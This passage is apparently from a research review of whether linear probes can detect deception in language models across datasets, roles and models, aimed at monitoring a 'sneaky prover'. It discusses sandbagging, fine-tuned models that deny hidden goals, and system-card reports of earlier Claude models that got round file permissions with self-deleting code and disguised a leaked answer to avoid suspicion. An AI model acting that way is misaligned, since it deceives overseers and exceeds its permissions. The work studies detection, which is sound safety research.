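Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built the best-known probe of this kind. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they trained it on instruction pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct processed the same factual statement twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. The statement's words don't change, so the probe has to rely on the difference that the instruction makes to the activations. It is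 a logistic regression, which turns an activation *h* into a probability of deception:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the probe's weight vector *w* and offset *b*. The vector *w* is the candidate deception direction, and the probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along it.

The researchers then tested probes on situations very unlike one-sentence facts. In one, a simulated trader hides insider trading from its manager. In another, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, an independent check, reproduced all nine published values from the scores Apollo released.

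The same check found much worse transfer in smaller models. It covered five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of Apollo's datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging). Probes were trained on each dataset and tested on the other two. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset, which is slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones.

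This doesn't refute the 70B result, because the check changed more than the size of the model. Its probes were trained on whole scenarios instead of instruction pairs, and the small models were processing lies that the 70B model had written. Probes trained on scenarios can also learn shortcuts. Even in the 1B model, a probe trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging, which suggests it had learned some quirk of the multiple-choice format. Instruction pairs remove many of these shortcuts by keeping the text fixed, but they make the probe depend on the wording of the instruction. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance.

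### An axis from fifteen characters

If one instruction makes a probe too specific, averaging over many deceptive characters might help, because their individual quirks should partly cancel out. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried this with Llama 3.2-3B. They prompted the model to play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a "plausible denier", and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower, an archivist and a fact checker. They also added the default assistant.

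Each character answered ten questions about leaving things out, under two versions of its instructions. One was what to include in a project handover when earlier warnings matter but reflect badly on the speaker. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer-14 activations over every token of a response, then over all of a character's responses, to get one vector per character. They then subtracted the mean of all the characters' vectors from each one, leaving only the differences between characters.

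The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant lay near the honest group. The separation is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen characters that differ mainly in honesty. The assistant's position is more informative because nobody had instructed it to be honest.

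A second axis does use the labels, taking the difference of means between the deceptive and honest characters. Both this direction and the first component transferred without further training to five deception datasets that were not used to build them, including a conversational game and a set of harmful choices made under pressure. Later components were less reliable.

Mahadik and Skapars also trained probes on each activation's positions along the first three components, instead of on the full activation. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. It sometimes made a probe worse on its own dataset, and a few transfers that were already strong declined. One would expect this pattern if the discarded directions held details specific to each dataset. The researchers saw broadly similar results in Llama 3-8B.

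The personas may not account for all of the improvement, though. A probe with three inputs can learn much less irrelevant detail than one with thousands, whatever those three inputs are. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared their axis with random subspaces and with the datasets' principal components, but the improvement they claim in their conclusions is over raw activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* used no personas. It projected activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onto a few principal components of the ordinary training data, and its probes then did almost as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets. So a small shared subspace does seem to exist, and personas are one of several ways to find it.

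Using this method on a prover would also take it outside the conditions in which it works best. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the persona it has adopted, so a direction taken from the default assistant may work less well when the model plays a sneaky role.

### Other topics, other models and one template

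*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the widest transfer, across topics, languages and models. The simplest experiment used 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A small Qwen model answered plain questions honestly but lied when the prompt proposed a fiction game in which the right answer counted as wrong. A probe trained on one topic separated lies from honest answers on the other two, with an AUROC of 1.0 for all six pairs of training and test topics.

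A probe trained on English lies also scored 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, but Nyoma warns that it may have learned the prompt template. Every lie followed the fiction-game prompt and every honest answer followed a short direct question, so a probe that detected only the fiction game would also score 1.0. The score stayed at 1.0 after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones, which rules out prompt length as the explanation but not the template.

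Moving a probe between models takes an extra step, because two models' activations have different sizes and their coordinates have nothing to do with each other. Nyoma chose 48 neutral "anchor" prompts and described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations those prompts produce in the same model:

$$r(h) = \big(\cos(h, a_1),\; \cos(h, a_2),\; \dots,\; \cos(h, a_{48})\big)$$

Every model then produces a list of 48 numbers, and each position in the list has the same meaning for all models. Probes trained on one model family (Qwen2.5, Phi-3 or SmolLM2) and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

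To address the template problem, Nyoma added a bluffing game whose prompt tells the model to make the user believe something false. The mean AUROC was 0.821 when both the model family and the format of the lie changed. This is better evidence than the perfect scores, because a detector that recognizes only fiction games should fail on bluffs. Some of the evidence is fragile, however. When Nyoma padded the prompts to equal length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding may have disturbed Phi-3, but Nyoma does not settle this. Both formats also tell the model to mislead, so the shared signal could still be a response to that kind of instruction.

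*Rift* also tries to separate lies from mistakes, which matters for a prover that produces both. Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless the word "TRIGGER" appeared in the prompt, in which case it gave a wrong answer. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured each model's *residual rank*. This treats the activations for a prompt as a matrix with one row per token and asks how much of it lies outside its eight main directions:

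$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along each direction, ordered from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 small, the triggered lies had a residual rank of 0.165, compared with 0.077 for the naive liar's identical wrong answers. Nyoma takes the difference as a sign of conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

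The trigger word could explain this result just as well. Honest answers from the first model, which also had no trigger in the prompt, scored 0.076, almost the same as the naive liar. Prompt length also affects residual rank, which is exactly zero for prompts of eight tokens or fewer and tends to rise with extra tokens. In a later experiment on Qwen, padding the honest prompts closed about a quarter of the gap between honest answers and lies. The padding was a repeated "Note:", which probably adds less variety to the activations than a real instruction of the same length. The Phi-3 scores are more encouraging, at 0.117 for honest answers, 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.300 for lies, but Nyoma did not match those prompts for length.

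Steering across settings has had mixed results. Adding Nyoma's lie direction to a Qwen model's honest answers never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies never restored the truth. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* had much more success with a single honesty direction, taken from a model before any harmful training. Steering with it raised the rate of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2% when prompts called for dishonesty, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models with emergent misalignment. It also raised the innocent players' win rate in the social deduction game Among Us from 49% to 95%. The direction still worked after the model it came from was fine-tuned further. A direction found in a prover before the game begins might therefore still be usable once the sneaky role exists.

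### Lies that leave no trace in the text

In most of these experiments, a careful reader with the full transcript could identify the lie. Late-round sneaky solutions are harder to identify because the reader doesn't know what the model had worked out. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on easy cases also work on hidden ones like these.

They define a *knowing falsehood* as a statement that the model believes to be false. It is *contextual* if something earlier in the transcript establishes the truth. Otherwise it is *introspective*, and identifying it requires knowledge of the model. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled from context alone. In about three quarters of them, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an earlier exchange, and the model's reply is true in some versions and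 false in others. The set pairs both honest and deceptive first answers with both honest and deceptive replies, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the first answer was wrong.

At test time, the researchers append a question like "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The result is the difference between the probe's two scores. The table shows how probes performed on introspective falsehoods.

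| Test | What makes the statement a knowing falsehood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted exam questions | The model gave another answer in 10 out of 10 attempts without the hint | Near the maximum for the best probe in Qwen3.5 models from 9B up |
| Politically sensitive questions | Models developed in China sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes repeat an official falsehood | At least 0.98, except in the smallest model |
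| Denied hidden goals | Fine-tuning gave the model a goal and taught it to deny having it | 0.904 to 0.997 for five of eight models |

One comparison isolates the signal that cannot come from the text. Two fine-tuned models both denied having the same goal, but one of them did have it, so the same sentence was a lie from only that model. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold that caught 94% of the lies, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

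These results are stronger evidence for a shared signal than for a single direction. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe for each model on the same transcripts, so only the training data carries over between models. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that combines many tokens and six layers. They also trained one linear probe per layer and averaged the scores. In a test where AI agents secretly pursued a second task, the linear probes scored within 0.05 of the best probes on most large models. On Kimi K3, one of the largest, they scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the best probe. Much of the signal is therefore linear, though in some models part of it is not.

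The appended question may also account for some of the transfer. It turns a political falsehood, a wrong exam answer and a denied goal into the same task, judging a "Yes" or "No" about truthfulness, which is also the task in most of the training data. A much simpler measure, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" after the question, does about as well as the probe on the hidden goals. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe could score well on this test even if no deception direction was active while the model wrote its statement, because the question could cause the model to compare that statement with information it has stored.

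Training on many kinds of lie does not guarantee that detection will transfer to new kinds. Anthropic collected lies that open-weight models told in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out.

### A deceptive role that the probe detects in only one mode

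One of the eight models with hidden goals is role-conditioned. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer questions about GPUs (the chips that run AI models) towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. It also learned to deny doing so. For free-tier users, a penalty during training kept its behaviour close to the original model's.

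When an enterprise user asked about the goal, the probe distinguished the model's false denials from its honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, detecting 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When a free-tier user asked, the same model gave the same denial, but the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe detected only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial was not a knowing falsehood in that role, and the probe was correct not to flag it.

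This is closer to a prover than anything else in the probe literature, and it is consistent with a shared signal that one role activates and the other does not. It also means that a test of only the helpful role could miss what the other role does. The comparison is imperfect because training kept the free-tier role near its starting point, whereas a prover's helpful role changes along with the sneaky one.

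The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the subject closest to the sneaky prover's work. Its AUROC on that model's denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the example. A sneaky prover may likewise produce bad proofs reliably but not represent that fact when someone asks about it.

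### Deception features in deployed models

Developers have also found features related to deception in their largest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model, describes an SAE with about 3 million features. In one test, an early version of the model received fake search results claiming that Anthropic had dissolved its interpretability team. The model answered the user's question without mentioning these results. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was active, and so was one for ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions or false information that an outsider plants in a model's input. The first feature was also active when the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. In both cases the model left the planted text unmentioned, though in the second it is hard to see who was harmed or misled.

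The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, covers more serious cases, all from earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that would run with higher privileges and then delete itself. Features for concealment and "strategic manipulation" were active as it wrote and ran this code. In another, the task barred the model from looking up the answer, but an overly broad search returned it anyway. The model submitted that answer and widened the confidence interval so the result would not look suspicious. The strategic-manipulation feature was active here too, along with one for avoiding suspicion.

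The second episode contains both a mistake and a deception by the same model on the same task. No feature of concern was active when the model wrote the overly broad search, but several were active once it began to hide what it had seen. A prover study would look for this kind of difference between honest errors and sneaky ones. But this is only one transcript, and Anthropic also found the strategic-manipulation feature in a third episode, where the model was searching a file system for grading criteria and had not yet told anyone anything.

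### Narrower or broader than deception

Some of these signals cover only part of deception. The FIBS probes target statements that the model believes to be false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately leave out intent and statements that are true but misleading. A sneaky solution with a false final answer would count if the model believed the answer was false, but a solution that misled the verifier only through emphasis or omission would not.

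Other directions cover a wider range of behaviour. Mahadik and Skapars built a second axis that combined their deceptive and honest characters with ten others, five sycophantic (such as a flatterer and a yes-man) and five blunt or critical. Probes using this axis often transferred better between deception and sycophancy than ordinary probes did. A flatterer may believe the praise, so what the two behaviours share is probably broader than lying. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, argues that the common element is concealment, because a direction for self-chosen deception in four models had a cosine of 0.98 to 1.00 with a direction for concealment. But if mostly the same responses were graded as deceptive and as concealing, the two directions would nearly coincide whatever the model represents.

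Role-play is the most difficult case for using a single deception direction on a prover. The Opus 4.5 system card describes a "fraud/deception" feature that is most active on scams and false identities. Anthropic found that it often activated when someone asked the model to play a human character, even for harmless tasks such as practising customer service calls. In one example, it activated on an instruction to write empathetic, professional emails, before any request for something misleading appeared in the prompt. The sneaky prover's prompt also assigns a role, and it includes an explicit statement of dishonesty in capital letters, so a similar feature could be active before the model writes any of the solution and stay active through every correct step.

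## The view that different deceptions are represented separately

The hypothesis that a model represents different deceptions separately could explain why probes transfer so unevenly. Overstating confidence, leaving out an awkward fact and inventing a source all mislead a reader, but a model may compute them in unrelated ways. A prover can also mislead in its helpful role, for instance by sounding certain about a step it cannot justify. If the hypothesis is right, the prover's activations at that step may be no help in recognising the errors it plants in its sneaky role.

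### Sixteen kinds of deceptive instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the 2,000-probe comparison mentioned earlier. The researchers trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B and varied the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

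These percentages alone don't show that the model represents different kinds of deception separately. They would look the same if some instruction pairs made better probes for every kind. Evidence for separate representations would have to show that the best pair changes with the kind of deception.

The researchers trained probes on instruction pairs for 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, forgery and concealment. The pair for evasion, for example, contrasts answering directly with deflecting or changing the subject. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. The baseline probe, trained on a generic contrast between an honest and a deceptive person, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Using whichever of the 16 types worked best on each dataset raised the mean to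 0.797.

| Dataset | Baseline AUROC | Best AUROC among the 16 types |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the prompt tells the model to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A generic probe detects lies almost perfectly when the prompt openly asks for them. When the model is under pressure, the same probe ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than not. A probe trained on giving "the more favorable or convenient answer" usually ranks the lies as more deceptive, but with an AUROC of 0.697 it still makes many errors.

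In one of the pressure scenarios, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is asked whether the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. A sneaky prover's role calls for a wrong answer, so a generic probe might flag its correct steps for the same reason.

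### Choosing the probe after seeing the results

The 0.797 will be high partly by luck, because the researchers picked the best of 16 probes for each dataset using the same data on which they reported its score. On the pressure dataset, which has about 200 responses, the best of 16 equally good probes with true AUROCs near 0.5 would beat their average by about 0.07 if their errors were independent. The actual probes' errors are correlated, which reduces the effect, but luck could still explain some of the mean gain of 0.108. It could not plausibly explain the gain of 0.323 on the pressure dataset.

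The differences between probes are mostly real. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. On the pressure dataset, they chose the same probe in nine of ten random splits.

Natarajan and colleagues also needed to show that someone could choose the right probe in advance. They generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types, with wording unlike the training instructions. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. These results partly support the claim, but the synthetic prompts also instruct the model to commit a particular deception, so a probe may recognise a familiar kind of instruction. On several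 datasets, including evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, which the researchers take as a sign of some shared signal.

The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores to the same responses, with an average correlation of 0.85. Those for concealment, overt lies and four other types formed a less closely correlated group, and the probe for counterfeit evidence belonged to neither group. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 types of deception draw on a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions. Luikham similarly reads the work as evidence that types can have different representations even though some overlap heavily.

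A sneaky prover is hard to match to one type of deception, because writing 36 for 5 times 9 is an overt lie, leaving the error unmarked is concealment, and supporting it with invented reasoning resembles forgery. A researcher would probably have to try several probes and then confirm the best one on new problems.

Training one probe on many kinds of deception doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained Apollo's type of probe on the more varied instruction data from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on 31 open-weight models, which had lied for many reasons, including pressure, role-play and direct instruction. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. However, the original generic probe's score on such a mixture is hard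 to reconcile with completely separate representations.

### Probes that work only on their own dataset

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a new probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The generic probe's poor results therefore don't mean that Gemma's activations lack the information needed to separate deceptive responses from honest ones.

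But near-perfect probes for separate datasets don't show that the datasets share a signal, because each probe only has to work on one dataset and could use a different cue. The cue may not even concern deception. The earlier sandbagging probe, for example, seemed to have learned a quirk of the multiple-choice format.

The same pattern appears in work on Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a benchmark containing lies that open-weight models generated, organised by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples in the style of the benchmark and on 1,000 responses from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four of the benchmark's subsets. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B about two thirds of the way through its layers.

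| Subset | The lie | Probe on the response | Probe on a follow-up question | Follow-up probe trained on the same subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Claiming a property the model believes it lacks, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
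| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Averaged over the four subsets and two depths, the response probe scored 0.47 and the probe trained within each subset scored 0.93. Because these two probes read different tokens, a fairer comparison for the within-subset probe is the other follow-up probe, which averaged 0.41. Both follow-up probes read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and differ mainly in their training data.

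Moustafa and colleagues tested technical explanations for the failed transfer. Reading a deeper layer helped on the convincing game and the gender secret but lowered the response probe's AUROC on harm-pressure choice from 0.64 to 0.31. A nonlinear probe that could combine pairs of activation values averaged 0.42, slightly worse than the linear probe. In Gemma-2-27B, SAE features did no better overall than ordinary activations. The type of lie in the training data mattered, but no type was best everywhere, and a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never best. The simplicity of the probes therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures. But more flexible probes can learn the same misleading cues from the same data, so these tests do not rule out a common signal.

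The strangest result is for denied hazardous knowledge, where the probe's AUROC of 0.13 is far below chance; reversing its scores would give 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrication and this kind of denial in opposite ways. A more ordinary explanation is that the probe partly tracks whether a response looks acceptable. In this subset, the honest answer is that the model knows how to do something dangerous, while the lie sounds safe. The researchers acknowledge that differences between their training data and the benchmark probably contributed.

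Some of the labels are also doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's harm-pressure choice responses, it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest cases. They didn't check the Mistral responses, but similar errors there would tend to move every probe's AUROC on that subset towards 0.5, so accurate labels might put the scores of 0.31, 0.44 and 0.82 further from 0.5.

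### Truth may also differ between subjects

A related argument starts from how models represent correct and incorrect answers. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model had answered correctly. Probes transferred well between sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to or from mathematics and biology. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When the researchers made the probes use as few coordinates as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

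*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports even less similarity in small models. Across three question sets and five models of up to 8 billion parameters, no two correctness directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most of the cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value.

The cosines are weaker evidence for separate representations than the word "orthogonal" suggests. In Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space, the typical cosine by chance is 0.017, so a cosine of 0.5 would be about 30 times the chance level. Probes that use nearly disjoint coordinates may also be detecting the same information. When several coordinates carry that information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the others, and two probes may keep different ones.

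A stronger result is that a probe trained on six of the datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the six datasets' individual probes, which fell short too. But *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had more success with a wider range of training data. Its difference-of-means probe beat both baselines on seven of eight datasets from types of task it was not trained on.

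These differences between subjects matter more when a researcher tries to use a probe trained on facts about cities to detect a wrong sum than they do within a prover, since both of its roles solve the same problems.

### Why failed transfer does not prove separation

A probe can fail in a new setting even when both settings share a perfect deception signal. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. In every setting, the first is 1 when the model is deceiving and −1 when it is honest. The second measures how short the response is. When the model talks to customers, its lies are short and its honest answers are long, but when it writes proofs, the pattern is reversed.

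| Setting | Deceptive response | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to customers | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Writing proofs | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on customers has the direction (2, 4). It gives a deceptive proof a score of 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and an honest proof a score of 6. The probe therefore ranks every honest proof as more deceptive than every deceptive one, and the AUROC is 0. The separate directions for the two settings have a cosine of −0.6. But the first number alone identifies every deception, and a probe trained on equal amounts of both settings would find that number because the differences in length cancel out.

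In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that published probes make errors of this kind with Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true answers from the ordinary assistant and false answers from characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Apollo's instruction-pair probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but only 0.438 when both followed the character's prompt.

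Another test asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.170 on such questions, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on a mix of simple true and false statements and questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. In this data, following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The activations had therefore contained a usable linear signal, but the earlier probes had relied on something else.

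This probe detects whether a statement agrees with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That fits the shared-knowledge hypothesis at least as well as the hypothesis of a shared deception representation. The result is also limited because the researchers designed the training data to remove only the cues they had already identified, and they expect that others remain.

### Directions from general to specific

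Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, take a position between a single truth direction and entirely separate ones. They hypothesize that a model has some truth directions that work across all domains, some that work in only one, and others that work in a particular group of domains. They call it "flawed" to infer from a probe's failure to transfer between domains that no general direction exists, because the probe may have missed it.

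In their main experiment, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, and to varying degrees on insider trading, sandbagging and role-played lies. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model first answered a science or mathematics question, then changed its answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

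Transfer also failed on a dataset where the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers labelled true statements in this dataset as lies because the statements violate the user's expectation. A probe that tracks literal truth must fail this test, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the model represents truth in one way or several.

A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on single domains can miss it. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a probe can also succeed by combining separate directions. In the earlier example of activations with two numbers, if lies to customers change only the first number and deceptive proofs change only the second, the two deceptions have nothing in common, but a probe that adds the numbers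 detects both. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven of their datasets at once worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes, which they took as evidence for separate directions.

Ying and colleagues also explain why ordinary cosines can be misleading. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a difference between two probes has little effect if it lies where the activations hardly vary. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

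$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity between the probes. The relationship also held in simulated data without a language model, so it is a property of linear probes in general. A low ordinary cosine between probes for a prover's two roles would therefore be poor evidence that the roles use different representations.

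To show that general and domain-specific directions coexist, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases. After removing the shared directions, they could still train probes that worked in one domain but were near chance in most others.

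The researchers also erased the information that linear probes use to detect one kind of truth. Probes retrained on the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own domains but transferred to only some of the others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared structure lay in directions common to three to six domains, a pattern they call "patchwork".

However, the general direction may have little effect on the model's output. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction could be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the output. If so, a universal probe could be useful for monitoring even though the model has no universal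 mechanism for lying.

Sycophancy is the most relevant way a model can mislead in the helpful role, because it can come from trying to please the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user as separate behaviours, so sycophancy may itself be more than one behaviour. Ying and colleagues found that the gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods widened after pretraining. Probes trained on factual, logical and other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Further training can therefore make a model represent one kind of deception less like the others, and rewarding a sneaky prover thousands of times for subtle mathematical errors might have the same effect.

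### Lies a model learns in training

A prover's sneaky role comes from training as well as from a prompt, but most of the probes above were trained on prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lying with trained lying using 13 fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models. Each version had a hidden behaviour that it mentioned in its written reasoning but denied in its answers. Apollo's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies by the original models and 0.52 on the trained denials, where 0.5 is chance. The accuracy of a probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

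Fine-tuning seems to explain only one of the two declines. When the researchers used a prompt, without fine-tuning, to make a Qwen model hide its knowledge of a user's gender, Apollo's type of probe still performed at chance, so it probably failed because of the kind of deception. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The fine-tuned models learned from edited transcripts of prompted behaviour, so deception learned through rewards could differ even more from prompted deception.

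One of the hidden behaviours closely resembles a sneaky prover's. The model works out the answer to a mathematics question, looks for the most plausible mistake, and includes it in its solution. But Cooney and colleagues tested their probes on the model's later denials that it does this, not on the wrong solutions.

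## The view that roles share knowledge and preference features and use them differently

A model that deceives by working out the right answer and then looking for a plausible mistake needs the same arithmetic as it does to help. The hypothesis of shared knowledge and values is that the same holds for everything the helpful and deceptive roles know and want, so the two roles could share almost all of the model's internal features without sharing a deception feature.

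If the hypothesis is right, a truth probe trained on the honest role should still work in the deceptive one. A probe trained on the honest role's preferences should also predict the deceptive role's preferences, even where the two roles' preferences conflict. Researchers have tested both predictions, but not on a prover.

### Alice, Bob and the right answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the first prediction in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to judge answers correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Each of their 12 datasets had its own rule for Bob's errors. For addition, the rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so in Bob's role the model should mark 45 + 12 = 67 as true and 45 + 12 = 57 as false. Fine-tuning eight base models on each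 dataset separately produced 96 "quirky" models, each with both roles in one set of weights.

Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. Such a probe might learn to detect either the right answer or the model's upcoming output, because these are the same for Alice. To find out which, the researchers scored the probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe's predictions match the right answers, and 0 means they match Bob's. In the middle layers, the predictions mostly matched the right answers while the model was giving wrong ones.

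A stricter test also changed the difficulty. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured how much of the performance gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts sets the floor at 0.53, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them, compared with 89% when the difficulty did not change. On the datasets closest to a prover's work, it recovered 88% for multiplication, 81% for addition and only 49% for subtraction.

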